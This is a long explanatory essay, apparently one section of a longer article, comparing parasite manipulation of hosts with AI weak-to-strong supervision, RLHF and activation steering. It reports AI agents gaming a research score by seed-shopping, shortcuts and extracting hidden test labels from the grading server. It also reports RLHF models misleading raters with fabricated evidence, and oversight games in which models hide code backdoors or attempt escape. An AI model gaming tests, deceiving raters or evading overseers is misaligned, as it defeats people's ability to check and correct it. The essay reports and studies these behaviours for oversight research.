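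The evidence that the changes help the parasite is also better for this group than for most. *Hooking the scientific community on thorny-headed worms* reports that suitable predators ate more of the infected hosts in at least five species, which researchers have rarely shown for other parasites.

Hafer-Hahmann's analysis covers more kinds of worm. She found no decline with publication year, so the fall that Poulin detected may have ended. In the 32 papers that directly measured predation on hosts with mature worms, the average effect was 1.04 standard deviations, against 0.72 across all measures. This suggests that changes in behaviour are a reasonable guide to the risk of being eaten, but the plausible range for the predation average ran from 0.31 to 1.82.

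The strength of manipulation is also very hard to predict. For mature worms, differences between studies accounted for about 14% of the variation in estimates, while differences between host-parasite pairings accounted for 1.5%. None of the ecological factors that Hafer-Hahmann tested had a clear effect. Much of the difference between two published results may therefore reflect how researchers did the experiments, so the table does not reliably show which parasite manipulates best.

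Exaggerated retellings make this worse. Jean-François Doherty, who co-wrote two of the hairworm studies described earlier, warned in 2020 that exaggerated accounts of manipulation had begun to pass for fact. *Zombies without puppeteers* (Starks, 2026) repeats his concern that describing parasites in human terms can hide the complexity of the biology. Specialists exaggerate too. Libersat and colleagues write that the lancet fluke "takes over" an ant's navigational skills, but the evidence mainly concerns the ant's bite.

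### The missing substance

If nobody knows how a parasite changes its host's behaviour, it is hard to say how much input the parasite supplies, even if the change is real. Herbison, Lagrue and Poulin (2018), in *The missing link in parasite manipulation of host behaviour*, complain that most research on mechanisms does not establish the cause. Typically, researchers infect an animal, find a chemical change in its body and suggest that the parasite made that change to alter behaviour. But the change could also come from the animal's immune response or from processes that return its body to normal.

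Herbison and colleagues compare this with research on smoking. A scientist who knew that smoking raises dopamine in the brain but had never heard of nicotine would have a correlation and a plausible explanation, without knowing which substance links the two. They want researchers to find the equivalent substance for parasites, which they call a manipulation factor, and the part of the parasite that makes it. Neither was known for *Toxoplasma* in rats, or for a wasp whose larvae stop a caterpillar from feeding while they leave its body.

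Herbison and colleagues use the jewel wasp as their example of a well-understood case, because the venom clearly comes from the wasp and changes the cockroach. But the venom is a mixture, and the evidence is fairly weak for their claim that the cockroach stops walking because the venom affects cells that use octopamine. Dopamine seems to matter as well. The baculovirus gene *egt* may be a better example, at least in the gypsy moth, although how its enzyme leads to climbing is uncertain.

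Newer methods have produced many more leads but haven't yet solved the problem. *Alteration of host gene and protein expression by manipulative parasites* (Li and Poulin, 2025) reviewed studies that measured large numbers of genes or proteins at once. In 17 of the 23 host systems, infection changed genes or proteins involved in neuromodulation. This is weak evidence of a shared control point because the category is very broad. It includes the production of signalling chemicals, their receptors, the connections between nerve cells, and the growth of the nervous system. An illness unrelated to manipulation could easily change one of these.

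Li and Poulin found no clear pattern beyond this, and note that researchers still have to establish which changes cause the behaviour. This is difficult partly because parasites can act through nerves, hormones, neuromodulators or the immune system. *Comparing mechanisms of host manipulation* points out that these systems are so interconnected that any one route is hard to isolate.

A parasite might not need a special substance to change its host's behaviour. Hafer and Milinski (2015), in *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites reveals the mechanism*, studied *Schistocephalus* in its second host, the stickleback. They found support for the idea that the worm makes the fish take more risks by draining its energy. An experiment with hungry and well-fed fish gave a result consistent with this. If they are right, the worm's input is just the food it takes, and the fish's ordinary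 response to hunger produces the change in behaviour.

Starks describes an even simpler input. The insect *Xenos vesparum* lives in the abdomens of paper wasps, and infected workers desert their nests and gather elsewhere, where the parasites mate. Starks's laboratory inserted a two-millimetre piece of sterile nylon thread into workers' abdomens to measure how much energy they use to fight a parasite, and found that they unexpectedly used less energy than before. In a field enclosure, 6 of 13 wasps with the thread deserted their nests, compared with 1 of 13 that were only handled.

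That difference may be due to chance. A standard two-sided test on these counts gives about a 7% probability of a difference at least this large if the thread had no effect. Much of the raw data on energy use is missing, and Starks presents the results as a pilot. The results are still a useful warning, because a piece of nylon can't send signals and didn't evolve to control anything. Starks argues that biologists should start by assuming "passive manipulation", in which infection triggers a response the host already has and the parasite happens to benefit. Passive manipulation alone wouldn't be host manipulation as defined here.

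In *Laser-based selective killing of a manipulative parasite reveals partial reversibility*, Perrot-Minnot, Cézilly and Musset killed thorny-headed worms inside small freshwater crustaceans, and the hosts returned only partly to normal. So some of the changes seem to depend on the worm being alive, while others seem to outlast it. Similarly, the loss of fear persisted in mice that no longer had detectable *Toxoplasma*.

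### Four responses to 64 disturbances

If hunger or a foreign object in the abdomen can redirect an animal, the input can contain very little information. This seems to conflict with Ashby's law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of different possibilities, such as the disturbances that can affect a system or the responses available to its controller. The law limits how far a controller with few responses can narrow the range of outcomes.

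Suppose a system faces 64 kinds of disturbance and its controller has 4 responses. Suppose also that any two disturbances lead to different outcomes if the controller responds to them in the same way. However well the controller chooses, it must use at least one response for 16 or more disturbances (64 ÷ 4 = 16), so at least 16 outcomes remain possible. To guarantee a single outcome, it would need 64 responses.

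The same calculation works in bits, where each bit is one yes-or-no choice. The disturbances amount to six bits, because six such choices distinguish 64 possibilities. The controller's responses amount to two bits, so four bits of variety remain.

A parasite that can only signal "climb" or stay silent has one bit. If its host were passive, at least 32 of the 64 outcomes would remain possible. But a climbing insect deals with disturbances itself. It reaches across or goes around a gap between twigs, and grips harder when the wind blows. Different disturbances can therefore end in the same outcome, with the insect higher up, even though the parasite's signal was the same each time. The minimum of 16 in the first example depended on the assumption that this couldn't happen.

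Ashby's law still applies, but to the parasite and host together. The host supplies most of the variety needed to counteract disturbances, and the parasite adds one choice. The parasite can also tolerate a lot of variety in the outcome. For example, a virus that spreads by dripping from a dead caterpillar can succeed if the caterpillar dies on any of many leaves near the top of a plant.

This arrangement works only if the host's behaviour counteracts the disturbances that matter to the parasite. A mantis with a hairworm can get around obstacles on its way towards polarised light, but it responds to an asphalt road much as it would to a pond. If the worm has no other response to give, the mantis may end up at either one. The host can also use its abilities against the parasite. When a cockroach kicks a jewel wasp in the head, the wasp needs its own responses to counteract that disturbance.

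The law also helps explain why the jewel wasp has to lead the cockroach to its burrow. A simple signal is enough when the host's existing behavior leads to the outcome; otherwise, the controller has to do more itself.

### Controlling a network from a few points

Ashby's law is about the number of responses and doesn't cover where a controller has to act. Network theory addresses that question. In *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási modelled a network as nodes, each with a level of activity that depends on the nodes linked to it. An outside controller can add inputs to some nodes. The network is controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other state in finite time.

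The model is dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where x lists the activity of every node, A describes the links, u is the set of inputs, and B specifies which nodes receive them. Liu, Slotine and Barabási worked out the smallest number of nodes that need independent inputs, and called these nodes driver nodes.

If node 1 affects node 2, and node 2 affects node 3, an input to node 1 is enough to control all three. But if node 1 affects nodes 2, 3 and 4 directly, one input isn't enough in this model. The three receive the same signal, apart from its strength, so an input to node 1 can't set their activity independently. Two of them need their own inputs, so three of the four nodes are driver nodes.

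The general method is to choose as many links as possible without choosing two that start at the same node or two that end at the same node. Every node that no chosen link points to needs its own input. When Liu, Slotine and Barabási applied this to real networks, the results varied widely. Some networks of genes that regulate one another needed inputs to about 80% of their nodes, while the nervous system of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* needed inputs to about a sixth. Driver nodes tended not to be the nodes with the most links. These results show that some networks can be controlled from few nodes, but they give no general reason to expect that of a brain.

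Noah Cowan and colleagues objected in 2012 that these numbers depended on an unrealistic assumption, that a node receiving no signal keeps its activity forever. The activity of real nodes usually decays. A nerve cell returns to rest, for example, and a cell breaks down its proteins. In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, they showed that if each node has its own rate of decay, a single input signal is generally enough, although the controller may have to feed it into several nodes at once. Nodes 2, 3 and 4 in the example would respond to the same signal at different speeds, and a controller could use those differences to steer them separately.

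Cowan and colleagues concluded that if nearly every realistic network is controllable from one signal, we learn very little about a network by finding that it is controllable. They thought it more useful to ask whether a network is so close to being uncontrollable that nobody could control it in practice.

In *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* (2017), Gang Yan, Petra Vértes and colleagues tested the theory on the worm *C. elegans*, whose nerve cells and connections biologists had already mapped. They calculated which types of nerve cell the worm needs to control its muscles, and found 12. Earlier experiments had already linked most of them to movement, but one cell, called PDB, had no known role. When the researchers killed PDB with a laser, the worms lost much of their usual bias towards one side when making deep bends.

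The theory also predicted that, even among six similar cells called DD neurons, losing some individual cells would affect movement and losing others wouldn't. Killing DD04 or DD05 changed how the rear of the worm moved, while killing DD02 or DD03 had no such effect. This is good evidence that a map of connections can help identify cells that matter. But showing that the worm needs a cell to move normally doesn't show that someone could steer the worm by sending signals into that cell.

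### Controllable in principle, steerable in practice

A network can be controllable and still require enormous inputs. If five nodes sit in a row and each passes a tenth of its activity to the next, a controller has to raise the first by 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 units to raise the last by one. An input that large would destroy a real nerve cell before the signal reached the end of the row. Choosing the right input also requires information about the strength of the links and the current state of the network, because an input that is right for one state may be wrong for another.

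Parasites avoid most of this difficulty because they don't need to move a nervous system between any two states, which is the much harder task that the mathematics describes. An animal's nervous system settles by itself into a limited number of patterns, such as walking, grooming or sleep. To produce one of these patterns, a controller only has to push the nervous system far enough for the system's own activity to complete the change, just as a finger only has to push a light switch past the middle.

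The fly experiments are the best direct evidence that this kind of steering is possible. Activating a few cells was enough to set healthy flies running, and the researchers didn't have to specify how the legs should move. But they had to know which cells to activate, and finding them took a long genetic search.

Parasites acquired their control points through natural selection, which can find an effective input without a model of the nervous system. But the search is slow and uses up many parasites, and its result may work only in hosts with similar enough nervous systems.

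## Weak supervisors training stronger AI models

Most of the parasites described so far redirect abilities their hosts already have. AI researchers have had small models train large ones to test whether a weak supervisor can similarly get good work out of a strong model.

Most of these experiments use language models. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it for a particular task on a much smaller set of examples. Each example has a label, such as "correct" or "incorrect", and the model learns to predict the labels. When a task is too hard for people to judge reliably, some of their labels will be wrong. In the experiments, a weak model provides the labels instead of people.

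### The experiment and its score

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI set out the standard version of the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They first fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor or teacher, on correct labels. The teacher then labeled examples it hadn't seen, making some mistakes. Next, they fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels alone. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do with good supervision, and called this result the strong ceiling.

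If the student does better than its teacher on a test with known answers, the result is weak-to-strong generalisation. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of the questions correctly, the student 84% and the ceiling model 90%. The gap between the teacher and the ceiling is 30 points and the student has closed 24 of them, so the PGR is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

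A student with a high PGR can still make a lot of mistakes. In this example, the student gets 16 questions in 100 wrong and the ceiling model gets 10 wrong, so the student makes 60% more mistakes than it would have made with correct labels.

### Results from 2023

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. These models are now far out of date, but later work builds on the study's design.

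The results depended heavily on the task. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether a text expresses approval, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when their teachers were very weak. The largest students often recovered more than half. In chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing, though students could recover more than 40% when they were close in size to their teachers. On these puzzles, larger students recovered less of the gap than smaller students with the same teacher.

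The third task was to predict which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer. This task matters most for oversight because developers train reward models to make such predictions, then use them to score another model's answers during training. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

Burns and colleagues then tried to improve these results. For the language tasks, they also trained the student to be more confident in its own answers, even where those conflicted with the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made the results slightly worse when the student was not much larger than the teacher. For chess, they used a chain of models in which each one labelled examples for the next larger one. This improved the chess results, but it helped little on the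 language tasks in early trials and not at all with human preferences.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

The student learns only from the teacher's labels, so it is surprising that it does better than the teacher. Burns and colleagues attribute this to what the student learned in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code probably already has some way of representing whether code does what the user asked, so the labels only have to bring out the relevant ability, which researchers call eliciting it.

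One experiment supports this explanation quite directly. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the correct answer from the large model's internal activity, which steering vectors also alter. Averaged over several language tasks, the classifier was right 72% of the time with the original model and 78% after fine-tuning on the weak labels. Fully fine-tuning the model on correct labels gave 82%. So training on partly wrong labels made the right answers easier to extract from the model's internal activity.

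The kind of mistakes the teacher makes also matters. Imagine a teacher that marks sums as right or wrong and makes mistakes on a third of them. If the mistakes are random, the student can't find a rule that predicts them, and the simplest rule that fits most of the labels is arithmetic. But if the teacher mismarks every sum that involves carrying a digit, the student can learn that pattern and will then make the same mistakes.

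Burns and colleagues found signs of both. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did, even though a larger model has more capacity to copy them. Still, students often agreed with their teachers on more answers than the teachers got right, so they must have copied some errors. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy in predicting human preferences often rose at first, then fell before the student had gone through the examples once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but the researchers needed correct labels to identify that moment.

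### When the student inherits the errors

Recent theory makes this more precise. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) divide a teacher's error into a part that the student is able to reproduce and a part that it isn't. The student inherits the first part and filters out the second. In the simplest case, with errors measured as squared differences from the truth, the result is:

teacher's error = inherited part + filtered part

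student's error = floor + inherited part

The floor is the error the student would make even with correct labels, so the student beats its teacher only if the part of the teacher's error it filters out is larger than the floor.

Suppose the floor is 2 and the teacher's error is 5, split into parts of 4 and 1. A student that filters out the larger part has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, which is better than its teacher's. A student of the same teacher that filters out only the smaller part has an error of 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse. A less accurate teacher can therefore be the better choice if the student can't reproduce most of its errors.

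Li and Cai also prove that even unlimited examples without correct labels can't always reveal which case applies. They construct two situations that look identical without correct labels, yet the same teacher produces a student better than itself in one and a worse one in the other. A limited number of correct labels can distinguish the two. The proof covers only learners whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which isn't true of a fully fine-tuned language model, so it doesn't show how often this problem arises in practice.

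The number of labels also matters. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) analyse a teacher and student with the same capacity and training method. The student can still outperform the teacher, but often only with a moderate number of labels, because it learns too little from too few and can reproduce the teacher's errors if given too many. They cite a 2025 study in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the benefit in real language models too. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training the student for too long, and says the teacher's confidence should match how often it is right.

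Language models learn from human writing and become very good at predicting what people will say. Burns and colleagues point out that a future model might therefore find human errors easy to copy, whereas the student models in their experiments had never trained to imitate small models. If so, the experiments make weak supervision look more effective than it will be with human supervisors.

### Nine AI agents and a PGR of 0.97

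In April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. In this study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways to train a strong model with a weak one. The weak model, or teacher, had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the strong model, or student, had 4 billion. Both came from the Qwen family of openly available models. The task was again to judge which of two chat answers was better.

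Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, and all nine could share findings and code. A server held the correct test labels and returned a PGR for any predictions an agent submitted. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

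Several of the agents' methods used information already in the student. One estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, partly from the student's preference between the two answers, and corrected the labels accordingly, reaching a PGR of 0.78. Another kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the way the student represented similar texts, and reached a PGR of 0.75. Their success is further evidence for the elicitation explanation.

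The 0.97 figure probably overstates how well the best method works. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test questions helped guide the search. The comparison with people was also uneven, since the agents started with the researchers' methods and worked far more hours.

Testing the methods on new tasks was fairer. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The best human-tuned method scored about half as much on code. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied on the student's untrained judgements, which were much poorer for code than for mathematics.

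The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a publicly released Anthropic model. It improved the result by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The full report identifies this as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78, although Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats that description. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the method that reached 0.97 would also have failed. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the larger model's preferences poorly. They had asked it only to choose A or B, without letting it reason first, and the resulting preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

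### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the PGR without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, which made the teacher unnecessary. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, and grouped solutions by which AI model had probably written them, since some models made more mistakes than others. Some agents repeated the same training method many times with different random settings and kept whichever version scored best.

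In the most inventive trick, an agent extracted correct labels from the server by changing its answer to one test question, keeping the rest fixed, and checking whether the PGR went up or down. It did this for the five questions it was least sure of.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them. The shortcuts on mathematics and code are especially worrying because they also worked on the harder questions the researchers had set aside as a check. A method can therefore pass a test on unfamiliar questions without involving any learning from a weak supervisor.

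### Trusting some labels and replacing others with criticism

A student would learn fewer errors if it trained only on the teacher's correct answers. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) filters the answers with a small network that reads the teacher's internal activity as the teacher finishes an answer and estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. The student then trains only on the answers with the highest estimates.

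On multiple-choice questions, the filter was about as good as having correct labels in five of eight combinations of teacher and student, better in one and worse in two. On chess puzzles, a teacher that solved 6.9% of the puzzles trained a much larger student to solve 44.1%. Trained on the same number of correctly labelled puzzles, that student solved 39.9%. The filter's advantage came mainly from which puzzles it selected, since the student did about equally well when the researchers kept those puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions. In another family of models, however, correct labels were clearly better, at 54.5% against 41.5% for the largest student.

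The filter has to be trained on questions with known answers. Those questions can differ from the ones it is later used on, but the filter becomes less reliable when the type of task changes, for instance from multiple choice to chess. This limits its use for work that nobody can check, unless people can find similar enough work that they can check.

A weak supervisor could also comment on the strong model's work instead of labelling it. A person who can't solve a problem may still notice that a solution ignores one of the conditions. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weaker one criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it. On a test of following instructions, the strong model's score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On competition mathematics, with a different pair of models, the score rose from 71.7% to 75.0%,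 but the test had only 60 problems, so the gain was two more correct answers.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the criticism. Jin and colleagues tested the effect of bad critiques by deliberately choosing ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where such critiques existed. On the instruction test, the score was 77.8% without criticism, 90.8% with ordinary criticism and 88.0% with the bad critiques, counting a question as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. The chance to revise may account for most of that gain. The comparison did not include a strong model revising its answers without any critique, which would have settled the question. On difficult science questions, however, the bad critiques removed the whole benefit.

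Jin and colleagues also trained strong models to answer as they would after receiving a helpful critique. The instruction score rose to 68.7% without a critic. But training used only critiques that led to a correct revised answer, so this method needs known answers too.

### Supervision without known answers

Researchers need correct answers to calculate the PGR in all of these experiments, even when the student never trains on those answers. The nine agents also needed the PGR to find better methods. If people supervised a model on work that nobody could check, they might not be able to tell whether they had recovered 20% of its ability or 90%.

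Pretraining may also have made the tasks artificially easy. Many of the questions, or ones much like them, probably appeared with good human answers in the text that the strong models learned from. Abilities beyond any human's would have no such examples and might be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues tried to test this in one experiment by having an old image-recognition network supervise a newer model that had learned from unlabelled pictures. The student still did much better than its teacher, so elicitation can work without labelled examples in pretraining, at least for recognising images.

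Most of the tasks also involve judging something rather than taking actions. Burns and colleagues studied how accurately a student could predict human preferences, but they didn't train another model to score well by those predictions. Such training would reward the second model for finding the predictor's mistakes.

### Training on approval

Developers commonly use human judgements to train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a reward model to predict the ratings, and then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to accept wrong answers that sound convincing, the training can reward the model for sounding convincing.

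*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this in two models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether the work came from a model before or after RLHF.

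After the training, the share of work that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that was correct barely changed. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for that task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on general preferences. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models made up more believable evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' simple tests. A method that had almost perfectly detected deliberate sabotage in another model did little better than guessing on these models.

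These results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one experiment and repeated it, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. The original figures may still show how badly raters do when the training score is seriously flawed, but they are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF.

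A strong model could also behave as intended only on questions that its supervisor understands. Jin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which strong models did this with weak supervisors. A supervisor that checked only the questions it understood would miss the problem.

### Oversight as a contest

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play against each other. One model, the guard, tried to maintain oversight, and the other tried to defeat it. The researchers then estimated how the guard's chances of success depend on the difference in general ability between the two models.

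They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess. If the opponent's rating is D points higher than the guard's, the guard's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400)). A guard 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. Each model had a general rating, based on how often people prefer its answers to other models' answers, and separate ratings for playing each side of each game. Being better in general might help a model much more on one side of a game than on the other.

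The estimated success rates for a general gap of 400 points were:

| Game | The guard's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing, since a judge who chose at random would be right half the time, though it is much higher than the others. The trend in debate was more encouraging, because judges improved as their general ability rose, while debaters became no better at winning.

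These rates already allow for help from intermediate models. Engels and colleagues call this nested oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Each step is easier than a single large one, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps has an 80% chance of success, all three succeed only about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The researchers used the number of steps that gave the best overall chance of success.

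The percentages are projections from trend lines. The one for hidden faults is hard to reconcile with the game results, in which even the strongest attackers won little more than half the time against the weakest guards. Stronger attackers did better mainly because more of their faulty programs worked as intended, and they were no better at hiding the faults that worked.

The opponents were also only following instructions to play a part. In Wargames, each side described its plans, and a third model decided what happened, so a persuasive plan could succeed even if no model could have carried it out. Engels and colleagues suggest training models to work against their overseers over a longer period. They couldn't do this with all the models they tested because many belong to companies that don't let outsiders retrain them.

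## Steering an AI model through small internal changes

Training on a weak supervisor's labels changes a model's parameters, or weights. Researchers can also alter the model's internal activity while it produces an answer, without changing its weights. This is the closest AI counterpart to a venom acting on one part of a cockroach's brain, because the experimenter makes a small change in one place and the model's existing mechanisms produce the resulting behavior.

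### Finding a direction and adding it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, and each layer adds its results to those numbers before the next layer uses them. These lists are the model's internal activity. Llama 2 7B, an open model used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list.

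To find a steering vector, researchers collect examples that show a behaviour and similar examples that don't. They record the activity at one layer for both groups and subtract one average from the other:

v = average activity with the behaviour − average activity without it

While the model is writing, they add a multiple of v to its activity at that layer:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activity, h' is the steered activity and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

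Suppose each list had only two numbers. Two flattering answers give (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). Two frank answers to the same questions give (1, 2) and (3, 4), which average (2, 3). The steering vector is the difference, (3, −1). If a new question produces the activity (2, 2), steering with α = 0.5 moves it to (3.5, 1.5), closer to the flattering examples, and α = −0.5 moves it to (0.5, 2.5). Steering also changes the second number, so if later layers use that number for something unrelated, such as arithmetic, that will be disturbed too.

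The basic method is open-loop because it adds the same vector whatever the model has just written. Researchers also have to search for a good layer to add it to, and that layer differs between models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In three of them, the best layers were between about a third and halfway through the model's layers, and in the fourth they were about two-thirds through.

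### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic showed how to find such directions automatically from a written description of a trait. They called these directions persona vectors. The traits they studied included evil (seeking to harm or manipulate people), sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) and hallucination (making things up).

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers have a model answer 20 questions under instructions to show the trait and, separately, to avoid it, using five wordings of each instruction. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and only answers that pass both tests go into the averages. Researchers then use the same kind of score to measure how far steering changes the trait on new questions.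 Chen and colleagues checked their judging model, GPT-4.1-mini, against human ratings.

Developers can also use the vectors to monitor training, by watching a model's activity along one of them to see whether the model is becoming more sycophantic, for example. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers can also subtract the vector after training to suppress a trait that training has introduced.

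Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when these directions form in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published copies from many stages of pretraining. Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from those early copies still steered the finished model. The early vectors only roughly matched the final ones, with a similarity that started at about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Some traits took longer to appear, and a vector for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Still, the result suggests that steering uses something the model learned from ordinary text long before anyone trained it to be an assistant.

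Some traits are much easier to steer than others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It counted a trait as steerable if it scored below 70 without steering and rose by at least 10 points at the highest strength. 28 traits were steerable in Qwen and 18 in gpt-oss. Most of the others, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were already so strong that steering hardly raised them. This is partly a ceiling effect, because the paper tested only upward steering and a score of 95 can't rise by 10 points. In Qwen, some pairs of steerable traits weakened each other when steered together.

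Steering a model towards a trait can also make it worse at other things. *MetaSteer* (2026) cites drops of 2–4% on tests of general ability, but the size of the drop depends heavily on how strongly researchers steer and which abilities they test.

### How reliable steering is

Early studies mostly reported average effects, which can hide many failures. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) instead measured how steering affected individual questions, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and two models. It tested how each model's preference for the target answer changed as the steering strength increased. On several sets, the preference moved in the direction opposite to the one intended for almost half of the questions.

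Some of this had nothing to do with the behaviour. On some sets, a model was easier to steer towards the target answer when that answer was labelled A, and on others when it was labelled B. This happened even though the researchers had taken the usual precaution of balancing the labels in the examples they used to build the vectors.

An alternative to steering a model is simply to tell it what to do. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 500 concepts, using two small models from Google's Gemma 2 family. Each model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer. A judging model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these three scores, which is zero if any of them is zero.

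Prompting scored 0.894 on average, while steering with a difference of averages scored 0.239. Fine-tuning also did much better than steering, with the best method scoring 0.741. A steering method that learns its direction through training reached 0.543. With every steering method, stronger steering made the models worse at following the instruction.

Another source of steering vectors is sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to break a model's activity into separate features. They scored 0.165 on the benchmark. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies that they can outperform simple baselines, so their place in the ranking is in dispute.

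The simple difference of averages was much better at detecting a concept than at producing it. When Wu and colleagues used it to detect whether a text contained a concept, it scored 0.942, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, slightly above prompting's 0.929. A direction can therefore accompany a behaviour reliably even when adjusting it is a poor way to control that behaviour. Biologists have the same problem with chemical changes in an infected host's brain, which may accompany a behaviour without offering a good way to control it.

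Researchers can now predict some of the failures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the pairs of examples differ in similar directions and the two groups of examples are clearly separated. In the two-number example, each flattering answer differed from its frank partner by (3, −1). If one pair had differed by (3, −1) and the other by (−1, 3), the average would have been (1, 1), which resembles neither.

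Raj's study, from November 2026, gives the clearest account of how much steering reduces a model's general ability. Raj steered seven behaviours up and down in each of four models, making 56 combinations. For each combination, Raj looked for the steering strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering the score on any of three general-ability tests by more than a set limit, then tested that same strength on new questions.

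Steering changed the average probability of the target answer by about 12 percentage points on the new questions, almost exactly as much as on the old ones. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the model.

General ability was harder to protect. A combination passed if steering still changed the behaviour and the loss on each of the three ability tests stayed within a set limit. With a limit of one percentage point, Raj found no usable strength for 32 of the 56 combinations, and only 9 of the other 24 passed on the new questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 passed, and with five points, 43 of 56. Some failures at the strictest limit may be due to the size of the tests, which made it hard to get the strong evidence Raj required that the loss was below one point.

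Steering also damaged abilities that Raj hadn't tried to protect. With the three-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by about 10 points on average. That test had 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations, so the average is more informative than any single result.

Steering also had uneven effects when the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two answers. On a scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy averaged 1.35 with steering against it, 2.29 with no steering and 2.77 with steering towards it. Hallucination averaged 1.86 with no steering and about 2.08 when Raj steered in either direction. A developer who had checked only the multiple-choice results could have tried to reduce hallucination this way and made it slightly worse.

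### A narrow lesson with broad effects

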